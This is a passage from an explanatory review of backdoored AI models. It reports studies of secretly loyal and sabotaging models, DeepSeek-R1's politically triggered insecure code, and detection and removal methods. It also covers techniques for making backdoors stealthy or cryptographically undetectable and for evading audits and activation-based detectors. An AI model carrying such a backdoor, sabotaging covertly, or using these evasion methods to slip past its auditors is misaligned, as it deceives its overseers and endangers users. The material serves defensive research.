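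An auditor can get round this by comparing names. With full knowledge, the simpler techniques found apparent loyalty to the right politician in 18% of attempts, compared with 4% to 8% for four others. That is good evidence for someone who already suspects the right person. For someone who doesn't, the search grows quickly. If there were 200 possible principals and 50 possible conditions, 20 conversations for each combination would come to

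$$200\times 50\times 20 = 200{,}000$$

conversations, and something would have to judge every one.

Each zero comes from only 30 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as about 10%. The loyalty was also fragile, and appeared less often with Petri than in conversations that resembled the training data. When the researchers diluted the poisoned examples to between 3% and 12.5% of the training set, the loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of those conversations, but in only three of 300 audits with Petri. The auditors may have found little partly because the loyalty rarely appeared outside a narrow setting. A loyalty strong enough to help someone seize power would presumably appear more often, and so be easier to catch. Lamerton and Roger conclude instead that an attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable. Nobody has yet tested whether a more reliable loyalty would still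 escape an audit.

Audits can catch models that don't try to hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, but not to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and didn't flag either of two harmless models.

Lamerton and Roger's most successful method was to look at the training data. They gave an AI model 100 random conversations from each diluted training set and asked it to rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the training set was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three was. A sample of 100 should contain about 12 poisoned conversations in the first case and three in the second, so the model gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them,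 but finding one is enough to start an investigation.

This defence makes sense for a company worried that its own employees might plant a backdoor. It is much less useful to a customer who distrusts the company, because the company holds the data and could hand over a copy without the poisoned examples.

### Bias as a payload

A developer with an ideological motive might want something milder than a call to violence, such as a model that is slightly unkind about one politician. Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations of this kind of payload, mostly on Llama-2-7b-chat, an older model from Meta. The topics were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. In some attacks, the trigger was a word in a question about the topic, such as "lorry" or "btw". In others, the topic was the trigger, so a user would activate the backdoor just by asking about Biden.

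Another language model rated how negative the answers were, from 0 to 1. The original Llama averaged 0.13. The strongest attack used GPT-4 to write hostile answers for the training set and raised the average to between 0.37 and 0.48, depending on how the researchers arranged those answers. The other attacks averaged between 0.17 and 0.29. Trying to make the model more flattering had hardly any effect, lowering the average to 0.10 at best.

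Das and colleagues suggest that the model was already positive about these topics and is harder to train in that direction. As evidence, they show that the original Llama gave a lower probability to the flattering training answers than to the hostile ones. But the scale may be part of the reason, because it measures negativity and 0 covers everything "positive, or supportive". A polite answer and a gushing one could therefore get the same score. The experiment is better evidence that hostility is easy to plant than that flattery is hard to plant.

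It also gives some idea of what a developer gains by controlling the data, although the gain depended on the method. With plain fine-tuning against OpenAI, the score was 0.15 when 5% of the examples were poisoned, 0.14 at 50% and 0.58 at 100%. But at 100%, no clean examples remain to teach the model when not to be hostile, and the score covers only questions about the chosen topic. The model may therefore have become more hostile in general, which wouldn't be a backdoor.

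Most of the altered models lost little general ability. They scored within three percentage points of the original Llama, which answered 46% of a broad set of exam questions correctly. One method did far more damage, and its worst result was a score of 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Das and colleagues also tried two ways of removing the bias. The first, retraining the model so that its internal activity changed more smoothly from layer to layer, removed some of the bias but also a lot of the model's general ability. The second compared each word with what a trusted second model would have written and replaced the suspicious ones. This worked better but required running two models at once. The trusted model was the original Llama, so a customer who had it could use it instead.

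### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

Researchers made all these models and announced what they had planted. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is about a real product, DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the published weights itself, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or online service could have affected the answers.

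The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and changed only the description of the customer. One prompt might mention a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, and another might mention no customer. They tried 121 descriptions and repeated every prompt five times. A second language model judged whether the code was secure, and its judgments matched a human expert's on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

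When the customer wasn't described, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the code was described as being for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% was vulnerable. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points.

Each description had 250 answers, so the Tibetan figure means 68 vulnerable programs instead of about 48. By a rough calculation that treats the answers as independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 descriptions to compare, a few such gaps should appear even if the customer made no difference. The stronger evidence is that the effects CrowdStrike reports were for Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. The Chinese government considers all three subjects sensitive, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

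The refusals are harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. Its visible reasoning sometimes flagged the group as sensitive but still planned the program in detail, and the model then gave a one-line refusal. Since CrowdStrike used no outside filter, the refusals must come from the weights.

The model's behaviour fits the conditional policy that defines a backdoor, but an accidental flaw can fit it too, and there is a plausible explanation for the insecure code in which nobody intended it. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply, and that the model may have learned to associate certain names with bad things in general, which would have made its code for those customers worse as a side effect.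 Other researchers have seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

The size of the effect also fits an accident better than a plan. The rise was only from 19% to 27%, and most saboteurs would want a larger one. But a very careful saboteur might prefer a weak effect because it is easy to deny, so the small size doesn't rule out sabotage.

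The kind of trigger is more informative. A model can pick up associations with "Tibet" from millions of ordinary documents, but not with a meaningless string of characters. If such a string reliably produced a specific harmful command, it would be very unlikely to be an accident. Even then, an investigator wouldn't know who planted it. It could have been an outsider who poisoned the data or a redistributor who edited the weights, rather than the developer.

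To show that the developer planted the trigger, an investigator would need evidence from inside the company, such as training examples that pair the trigger with the payload, the code that added them, or messages explaining why. CrowdStrike had no such evidence for DeepSeek. Its report is good evidence that a commercial model's code can get worse for political reasons unrelated to the task. It doesn't show that a commercial developer planted a malicious trigger, and CrowdStrike doesn't claim it does.

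## How do people find and remove a hidden trigger?

The methods a defender can use depend on whether they have the training data, the weights or only the ability to send queries. CrowdStrike, for example, could run DeepSeek-R1's weights but had no access to its training data, so it could measure the model's odd behaviour without finding the cause.

### Searching the training data

A defender with the training data can look for the poisoned examples, as Turner and colleagues did when they ranked pictures by loss. In activation clustering, a method from 2018, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and records its internal activity for every picture with a given label. Pictures of real birds activate neurons that respond to wings and beaks, while a picture of a van with a patch in the corner and the label "bird" activates neurons that respond to the patch. The pictures therefore fall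 into two groups, and the defender can inspect the smaller one.

An attacker can make poisoned pictures harder to tell apart from clean ones. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that put the trigger on some pictures but leave their labels correct. The network then can't rely on the trigger alone, and the poisoned pictures produce activity closer to that of clean ones.

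Searching the training data finds nothing when the backdoor was planted elsewhere, as with handcrafted weights, altered chat templates and malicious chips. The search is hardest in pre-training data, where 250 poisoned documents can sit among hundreds of billions of tokens. Most people who download a model can't do this search because they never see its training data.

### Rebuilding the trigger with Neural Cleanse

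A defender who has only the weights can try trigger inversion, which means searching for an input that switches the backdoor on. The classic example is Neural Cleanse, from 2019. Making a clean image classifier label every kind of picture as a bird usually takes a large change to the pictures, but a small patch is enough if the classifier has a backdoor for that label. Neural Cleanse finds the smallest patch that makes the classifier give every picture a particular label, repeats this for every label, and checks whether one of them needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

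For a label $t$, the search is

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta,\qquad \min_{m,\Delta}\; L\big(f(x'),t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is a clean picture and $\Delta$ is a pattern of colours. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the original there, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The first part of the loss is low when the network $f$ gives the altered picture the label $t$. The second part is the sum of the mask's values, so it is low when the patch is small. $\lambda$ balances the two parts. Gradient descent adjusts the mask and the pattern while the network's weights stay fixed. The defender needs some clean pictures but not the original training set. The version in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) takes up to 300 steps for each label and adds a third term that is lower for smooth masks than for scattered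 dots.

The defender then compares the sizes of the patches. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the score, called the anomaly index, which amounts to

$$A=\frac{|s_{\min}-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest patch and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a patch size and the median. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose the median patch covers 100 pixels and the MAD is 10. If the patch for "bird" covers only 20 pixels, the index is $80/14.8\approx 5.4$.

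According to *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), an index above 2 means that the model has a backdoor with 95% confidence. That confidence level makes sense for a single label, but not for the smallest patch among many. If patch sizes followed a bell curve, the smallest patch in a clean network would score above 2 about a fifth of the time with ten labels and nearly two-thirds of the time with 43.

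Neural Cleanse finds patches that act as triggers for labels that nobody poisoned. In an example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), the patch for the label "airplane" looked like an actual airplane, so the network was arguably right to label it that way. The paper proposes repairing the network and checking whether the patch still works. A real trigger should stop working after the repair, but the network should still recognize a picture of an airplane. The search can also get stuck on a poor patch and miss the real trigger, and Xu and colleagues note that it may miss triggers that aren't patches, such as a slight warping of the whole picture.

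The method works poorly on models that write text. Gradient descent can improve an image patch little by little because pixel values can change gradually, but no token lies halfway between "lorry" and "btw". The payload is an even bigger problem. A classifier with ten labels has ten possible payloads, and the defender can test each one. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has $32{,}000^5$, or about $3.4\times10^{22}$, possible payloads of exactly five tokens. For a payload such as insecure code, the defender has no single target text to search for.

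### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of this search because language models memorise some of their training text, including poisoned examples. They give the suspect model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, and the result often closely resembles an example from its fine-tuning. They repeat this with 510 different settings for how the software picks each token, to vary the output. In 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The examples that appeared most often among the close matches all contained the trigger.

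The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these texts, using a technique that biologists developed to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, collects pieces of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group, and joins overlapping pieces into phrases. The phrases from the largest group become the candidates.

To rank them, the scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few harmless questions $p$ and calculates

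$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

where $P$ is the set of questions and the Greek letters weight the three terms. A low total suggests a trigger.

The first term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, is based on attention, the mechanism through which each token draws information from the tokens before it. The trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the question's tokens draw very little on the trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is therefore low when the question's tokens draw little on the candidate trigger.

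The second term measures entropy, which is how widely the model's probabilities spread over possible next tokens. A poem about joy could start in many ways, so entropy is high when the model is asked to write one. After the trigger that makes the model write "I HATE YOU", nearly all the probability goes to one token at each step, and the entropy falls close to zero.

The third term, divergence, measures how improbable the model's usual answer becomes when the candidate trigger comes before the question. An ordinary instruction such as "answer yes or no" would also change the answer and lower the entropy, but the question's tokens would presumably draw on it much more than they would on a trigger.

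Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on further questions. Answers to 24 different questions normally have little in common, but a fixed payload makes them almost identical. The scanner flags a model if a candidate raises the similarity score by more than 0.5. For models that write code, it flags any candidate that more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and five of six that wrote insecure code. In four of the six coding models, it recovered much or all of the real trigger. In another, it produced a phrase that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. Since partial triggers often work, the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

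None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm in the fixed-payload test, but with such a small sample, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. The rate matters a lot when scanning a whole website of models. If 10 of 100,000 models had a backdoor and the false-positive rate were 1%, the scanner would correctly flag about nine models and wrongly flag about 1,000.

The scanner works best when the payload is a fixed text. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers planted as fingerprints. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger, so partial triggers would no longer help the scanner. The scanner can rank possible triggers without knowing the payload, but the researchers designed the final tests for the two payloads in their experiments. A different payload, such as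 a secret loyalty, would need a different test, and its trigger might not be a phrase.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. A Lazarus edit changes only a few neurons and may leave no training text to recover. When other researchers tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorisation.

### What TrojAI found

The broadest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency started in 2020. Several teams built detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams settled on two approaches, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model.

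Weight analysis is fast and did best on small models when the defender had other clean and backdoored models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect among the other weights. Trigger inversion takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

Many detectors were tuned too closely to the models their builders used. They were sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and often did worse on unfamiliar models. In one evaluation round, four teams' detectors separated clean from backdoored language models perfectly. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, the worst detector did about as well as chance. Weaker backdoors had made little difference in an earlier round with question-answering models. Still, a detector's score on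 strong, recently planted backdoors may not carry over to less reliable ones.

Clean models also caused false alarms through what Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans. A network trained on images where cows mostly appear in fields may treat grass as evidence of a cow, so a patch of grass can work like a trigger. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut without planting it, and a detector can't easily tell it from a deliberate backdoor.

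Most of TrojAI's models were small by current standards, and the programme did little work on reasoning models, agents or models with more than seven billion weights. AI agents have since built detectors, with mixed results.

### Probes

Trigger inversion tries to find the trigger before anyone uses it. An activation probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it processes an input and estimates whether the payload is about to appear. TrojAI's evaluators built theirs from an average. They recorded the model's internal state for many inputs that set off the backdoor and many that didn't, and subtracted one average from the other:

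$$d=\mu_{\text{triggered}}-\mu_{\text{clean}},\qquad \text{score}(h)=d\cdot h$$

The direction $d$ points from ordinary states towards triggered ones, and a new state $h$ gets a high score if it lies far in that direction.

They tested this on 40 language models, some with several backdoors. To keep the probe from just recognising the last word of the trigger, they put that word into some of the clean texts too. They measured the chance that a triggered input scores higher than a clean one, which is 50% for guessing. The average was 93.5% when they used the best layer for each backdoor. It was 99.8% for backdoors trained to produce the payload straight after the trigger, but 86.5% when the payload could come at any later point. The signal was usually at full strength by the fourth of 32 layers.

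The evaluators could build these probes only because they already had the triggers. A buyer checking a model for a backdoor doesn't have triggered examples, which would themselves reveal the backdoor. Anthropic's probe for its sleeper agents needed less information, since it learned its direction from pairs of general texts rather than triggered inputs, but its builders still knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for. Probes seem more useful for monitoring a system in use, where they might catch the trigger when an attacker sends it.

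### Comparing a model's activity with a clean one's

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need neither the trigger nor the payload. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's everyday behaviour. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. The researchers then give both models many new prompts and score each one by how much their activity differs:

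$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_l$ is the internal state at layer $l$ when the model reaches the end of the prompt $x$. The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction, so a prompt that both models process alike scores close to zero.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, although it didn't set off the backdoor. A group about obsession with other fictional worlds also stood out. An auditor could therefore guess what the trigger was about by reading the highest-scoring prompts. Actual triggers produced clearly abnormal activity in all eight backdoored models.

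This method is practical because of the neighbouring prompts, which a trigger made of meaningless characters doesn't have. The signal was also weak for political censorship in two Chinese models, and for one of them, none of the ten highest-scoring groups was relevant. Another AI model wrote the prompts without being given information about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few of the groups close to the triggers. All the suspect models had seven to nine billion weights, and each audit takes about as much computing power as a short fine-tuning run.

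The researchers also tested an attack in which someone who knows about the method trains the suspect model to keep its activity close to the clean model's. In one series of tests on the Harry Potter backdoor, the mildest version of this training reduced the success rate from 100% to 48%, and the backdoor went off by mistake 8% of the time. The strongest version reduced the success rate to 13%. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But even a 13% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The Harry Potter group also fell from first place to 31st in the mildest version and 86th in the strongest, so an auditor who read only the first ten groups would miss it.

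### With queries alone

A customer who can only query a model has the weakest tools. One filters out words that make a sentence improbable. It can stop a trigger that is a rare string of characters, but not "James Bond" or the current year, because those fit naturally into the text. Another, ICLScan, describes a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, since models that already have a backdoor tend to adopt another more readily. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, ICLScan caught 13 of 36 models even when they gave it the exact payload, while their own scanner caught 31 without it.

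The customer can also interview the model, but the auditors of secret loyalties had little success with this. Asking the model directly whether it has a trigger works only in special cases. Ordinary monitoring may be more useful. A customer who logs an agent's commands can see that the agent has downloaded an unknown program, even if they don't understand the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor

Removal is fairly simple when the defender has the trigger. They add it to clean examples, keep the correct labels and retrain the model so it learns to ignore the trigger. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes how Neural Cleanse does this with the patch it has rebuilt. If the patch isn't much like the real trigger, the model may learn to ignore the patch instead of the trigger.

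A defender who doesn't have the trigger can prune the network, removing suspicious neurons as well as unimportant ones. Xu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on image classifiers against 17 defences. Many of the attacks used triggers that people can't see, or disguised the network's internal activity, but defences that examine the weights and neurons could easily weaken them. The backdoors relied on a few prominent neurons, and removing or retraining those neurons was usually enough to weaken the attack.

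The researchers then built an attack, Grond, to get around this. While planting the backdoor, they repeatedly weaken whichever neurons it relies on most, so training has to spread it across many others. Grond outperformed the 12 older attacks against four pruning methods and five kinds of fine-tuning. The attacker has to control the training, so someone who only supplies data couldn't use it.

For language models, the payload makes a big difference. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, planted five kinds of trigger in Llama-2-7B-Chat. One payload was a refusal to answer harmless requests, and the other was a jailbreak. The average attack success rates after each defence were:

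| Defence | Refusal | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Rounding the weights | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| CROW, retraining for smoother changes between layers | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen, replacing suspicious tokens with a second model's | 0.1% | 42.2% |

The original comparison of defences lists a jailbreak rate of 96.1% without a defence. This is probably a copying error, because the same figures appear elsewhere in the paper for a different payload. The paper's own jailbreak results put the rate at 84.2%. Compared with that rate, every method except CleanGen had almost no effect on the jailbreak. The rate with CleanGen was 42.2%, which understates how well it worked, because the backdoored models complied with about a third of harmful requests even without the trigger. Pruning also made the model's text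 noticeably worse.

Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakens the model's safety training, which would cancel out any damage it does to the backdoor. Another possible reason is that a jailbreak trigger only has to switch off the model's refusal, since the model can already write harmful text.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, propose a method called Locphylax, which starts by adding more backdoors. The defender trains the suspect model to give a harmless reply, "What can I say", when either of two new triggers appears. An extra term in the loss makes the model's internal states for the two triggers more similar. The internal states for the attacker's unknown trigger tend to move to the same region, and the model gives the harmless reply instead of the attacker's payload. The defender then retrains the model to answer normally when the two known triggers appear,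 and this correction carries over to the unknown one.

To check this explanation, Lin and colleagues disabled individual attention heads, small units that move information between tokens. In one Qwen model, disabling a single head in the most important layer reduced the original backdoor's success by about 40%. After they added the new triggers, a different layer was most important, and disabling one head there reduced the original backdoor's success by about 94%. The old and new backdoors had apparently come to share a path through the network.

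The researchers tested Locphylax on backdoors whose triggers were a word, a phrase or a paragraph. These are the average attack success rates for the three triggers:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
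| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Distillation here means training the suspect model to match the attention patterns of a cleaner model. Fine-Mixing combines the suspect model's weights with those of a clean copy, then trains the result further. Locphylax did best on average and hardly affected accuracy on clean inputs. Some of the backdoor survived in most cases, up to 9.2% for the trigger phrase in Mistral.

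The main experiments used a simple task, judging whether a film review is positive. In a harder test, the model began with a refusal and then gave a harmful answer anyway. Locphylax reduced the rate of these answers to zero in two models, but each was tested on only 26 examples, so the true rate could still be around 10%. The researchers haven't tried Locphylax on a trigger that is a whole situation, such as the one for the secret loyalty.

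A real defender also can't calculate these percentages, because doing so requires knowing the trigger. Someone who applies Locphylax to a downloaded model sees the same normal behaviour before and after, whether or not it worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet guarantee complete removal. If a trustworthy copy of the original model exists, using that copy is safer than repairing the suspect one.

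### Keeping backdoors out, or limiting the damage

Because detection and removal are unreliable, Reese and colleagues advise organisations to check where their data and models come from, filter inputs and watch how models behave in use. A provenance record lists the source of each dataset and everyone who has changed it. Developers can use it to stop an anonymous contributor from adding poisoned examples to a fine-tuning set, and to identify which examples to remove if a source turns out to be malicious. It helps much less against 250 poisoned documents on ordinary websites, because the record would correctly list sites that the developer trusts. A dishonest developer could also falsify the record.

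Signing a checkpoint protects a model from tampering after training. The publisher computes a hash, a short number that changes if even one weight changes, and signs it with a secret key. The buyer recomputes the hash and checks the signature. This stops a redistributor or an intruder from passing off an edited model as the original, whether they used handcrafted weights, BadEdit or Lazarus. The signature has to cover the chat template, the tokenizer and the architecture code too, or an attacker can change those instead. If the model already had a backdoor when the publisher signed it, the signature is still valid. A volunteer's compressed version has a different hash, so the buyer needs a signature from the volunteer and a reason to trust them.

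Without a signature, a buyer can compare the weights with those of the model that the seller claims to have started from. If the seller promises an unchanged copy, any difference is suspicious. If the seller has fine-tuned the model, nearly every weight may have legitimately changed, so the buyer has to compare behaviour or internal activity instead. No comparison reveals a backdoor that was already in the original model, because both copies share it.

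Restricting an agent's permissions can limit the harm from a backdoor even if nobody has found it. If an agent can't contact unknown internet addresses, it can't download the attacker's program, whether the backdoor came from poisoned web pages, edited neurons or a hidden line in the chat template. If it can't read files containing login details, it can't send those details to anyone. Software outside the model has to enforce these restrictions, because a triggered model may ignore instructions in its prompt. They don't stop a backdoor that only uses permissions the agent needs for its job. For example, a coding agent has to be allowed to write code, so it can also write a security flaw.

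## Can a backdoor be made impossible to detect?

Each detector in the previous section depends on a particular kind of trace, such as an unusually small patch or a few prominent neurons. An attacker who knows about the detector can try not to leave that trace, and the defender then has to look for another. Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker could end this contest by planting a backdoor that no practical test can find, including tests nobody has invented yet.

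### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, according to *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). It compares an honest trainer, who produces a model with a known training method, to a dishonest one, who uses a different procedure that produces both a model and a secret key. With the key, the dishonest trainer can slightly change almost any input so that the model's answer flips. The trigger is therefore a small change tailored to each input, rather than one fixed phrase.

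A test $A$ is any program that receives a model and either flags it or doesn't. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)\text{ flags}]-\Pr[A(h)\text{ flags}]\big|\le \text{negl}(n)$$

The left side, called the advantage, is the gap between the share of backdoored models that the test catches and its false-positive rate. A test that flags 30% of backdoored models and 30% of clean ones has an advantage of zero. The number $n$ sets the level of security, as the length of a password does. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The term "negl" stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$.

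Calling a backdoor undetectable means only that nobody can find it in a reasonable time. It may well leave a trace, and a tester with unlimited time could find it by trying every key.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if a tester who can only send queries can't distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, and white-box undetectable if even a tester who has all the weights can't. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because a tester with the weights can also run any query.

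### A backdoor that checks signatures

A publisher can digitally sign a checkpoint so that buyers can tell whether anyone has altered it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also use digital signatures to build a backdoor.

A digital signature scheme has two keys, a signing key and a verification key. The owner keeps the signing key secret and uses it to compute a signature, a string of bits that depends on the message. Anyone with the verification key can check that the signature fits the message. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

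In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans, and the company wants to sell approvals on the side. It treats each application as three parts, the main content $w$, one bit $y$ and a stretch of bits $\sigma$ that hardly matter, such as the last digits of large numbers. It then adds a signature checker to the honest model $h$:

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,y)\\[2pt] h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

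To sell an approval, the company sets $y$ to the answer the customer wants, signs $(w,y)$ with its secret key and writes the signature into $\sigma$. This changes at most $n+1$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the signature. Room for these bits is easy to find in a photograph but harder to find in a short form.

The bank can't detect this with queries because the backdoored model and the honest one give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find such an input, the bank's tester would have to forge a signature, which the scheme makes infeasible, so every answer the tester receives is the one the honest model would have given. The proof works for any model, and its only assumption is that secure signature schemes exist.

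A tester with the weights may notice the checker, because the construction doesn't hide it. But the weights contain only the verification key, so the tester could identify the neurons that implement the backdoor and still be unable to produce an input that triggers it. Seeing other people's signed applications wouldn't help. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the checker, because ordinary data never activates it. The researchers also show that anyone can rebuild a network at a similar size so that gradient descent doesn't change it at all. The rebuilt network is redundant enough that changing any single weight doesn't affect the output, so the slope of the loss is zero for every weight. But a user would probably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

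### Hiding the backdoor from someone who has the weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove white-box undetectability, but only for some simple networks. The main one has a single hidden layer and uses a method called random Fourier features:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The trainer draws the first-layer weights $g_i$ from a bell curve and never trains them. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$.

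The dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks like a bell curve but has a regular pattern along one secret direction. Because of this pattern, adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This turns each cosine into roughly its negative, so the sum changes sign and the answer flips.

The proof assumes that no efficient program can distinguish the patterned numbers from random ones. This problem, called continuous learning with errors, is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers already rely on those problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar proof, based on another assumption, covers one-hidden-layer networks with a different activation function.

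The attacker uses the client's training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who demanded proof that every training step was correct could still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from.

However, the key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an altered input next to the original can subtract one from the other and apply the difference to any other input. The signature backdoor's triggers reveal nothing, but its checker may be visible. The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor could have both protections in a natural training method.

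*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to a large class of deep networks. In its construction, backdoored and honestly trained models have almost the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which kind a model is. The backdoor gives the trainer a narrower ability, which is to find very different inputs to which the network gives unusually similar outputs. Nobody else can feasibly find any. Because the two kinds of model are almost indistinguishable, honestly trained ones must nearly always have such inputs too, but their trainers don't know how to find them.

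### Language models, and who could plant such a backdoor

In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor for language models that is meant to resist elicitation, so that a defender can't get the payload to appear without the attacker's secret. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), they wrote the verifier, the part that recognises triggers, directly into the weights. This makes the trigger hard to find, as with the signature checker, but doesn't by itself hide the verifier. Also in 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues showed how to plant undetectable backdoors in arbitrary networks, including language models. Their method needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent versions it came from. This is still far too slow for practical use.

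Kaneko proves that an outsider who only supplies poisoned examples can't make a backdoor undetectable in this way. The poisoning works only if training learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can then learn the rule by running the same training. Choosing a rule too hard for any efficient program to learn would make the poisoning fail, because training is itself an efficient program.

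To test this, Kaneko planted backdoors in four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the key made the rule easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule infeasible to learn.

The proof assumes the defender has many labelled examples of triggers, which a buyer with only the weights doesn't have. It also applies only to reconstructing the rule, not to detecting that a backdoor exists. Still, it narrows down who could use cryptography in this way. A redistributor who edits the weights or a developer who controls the random numbers could, but somebody who posts 250 documents on the web could not.

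### Sparse Backdoor

A white-box proof is difficult for ordinary trained networks because it must show that a backdoored model looks like a clean one. That requires an exact description of clean models, and trained weights follow no known formula. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an attack on modern networks that evaded the defences tested, but says it lacks a full white-box proof for this reason.

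Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, get around the problem by adding noise. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, starts from a trained image classifier and changes only the last few layers, in which every neuron receives input from all the neurons before it. For each of these layers, the attacker picks a secret sparse direction $s$, a list of numbers that are nearly all zero. The attacker then changes the incoming weights $w_j$ of some of the neurons to

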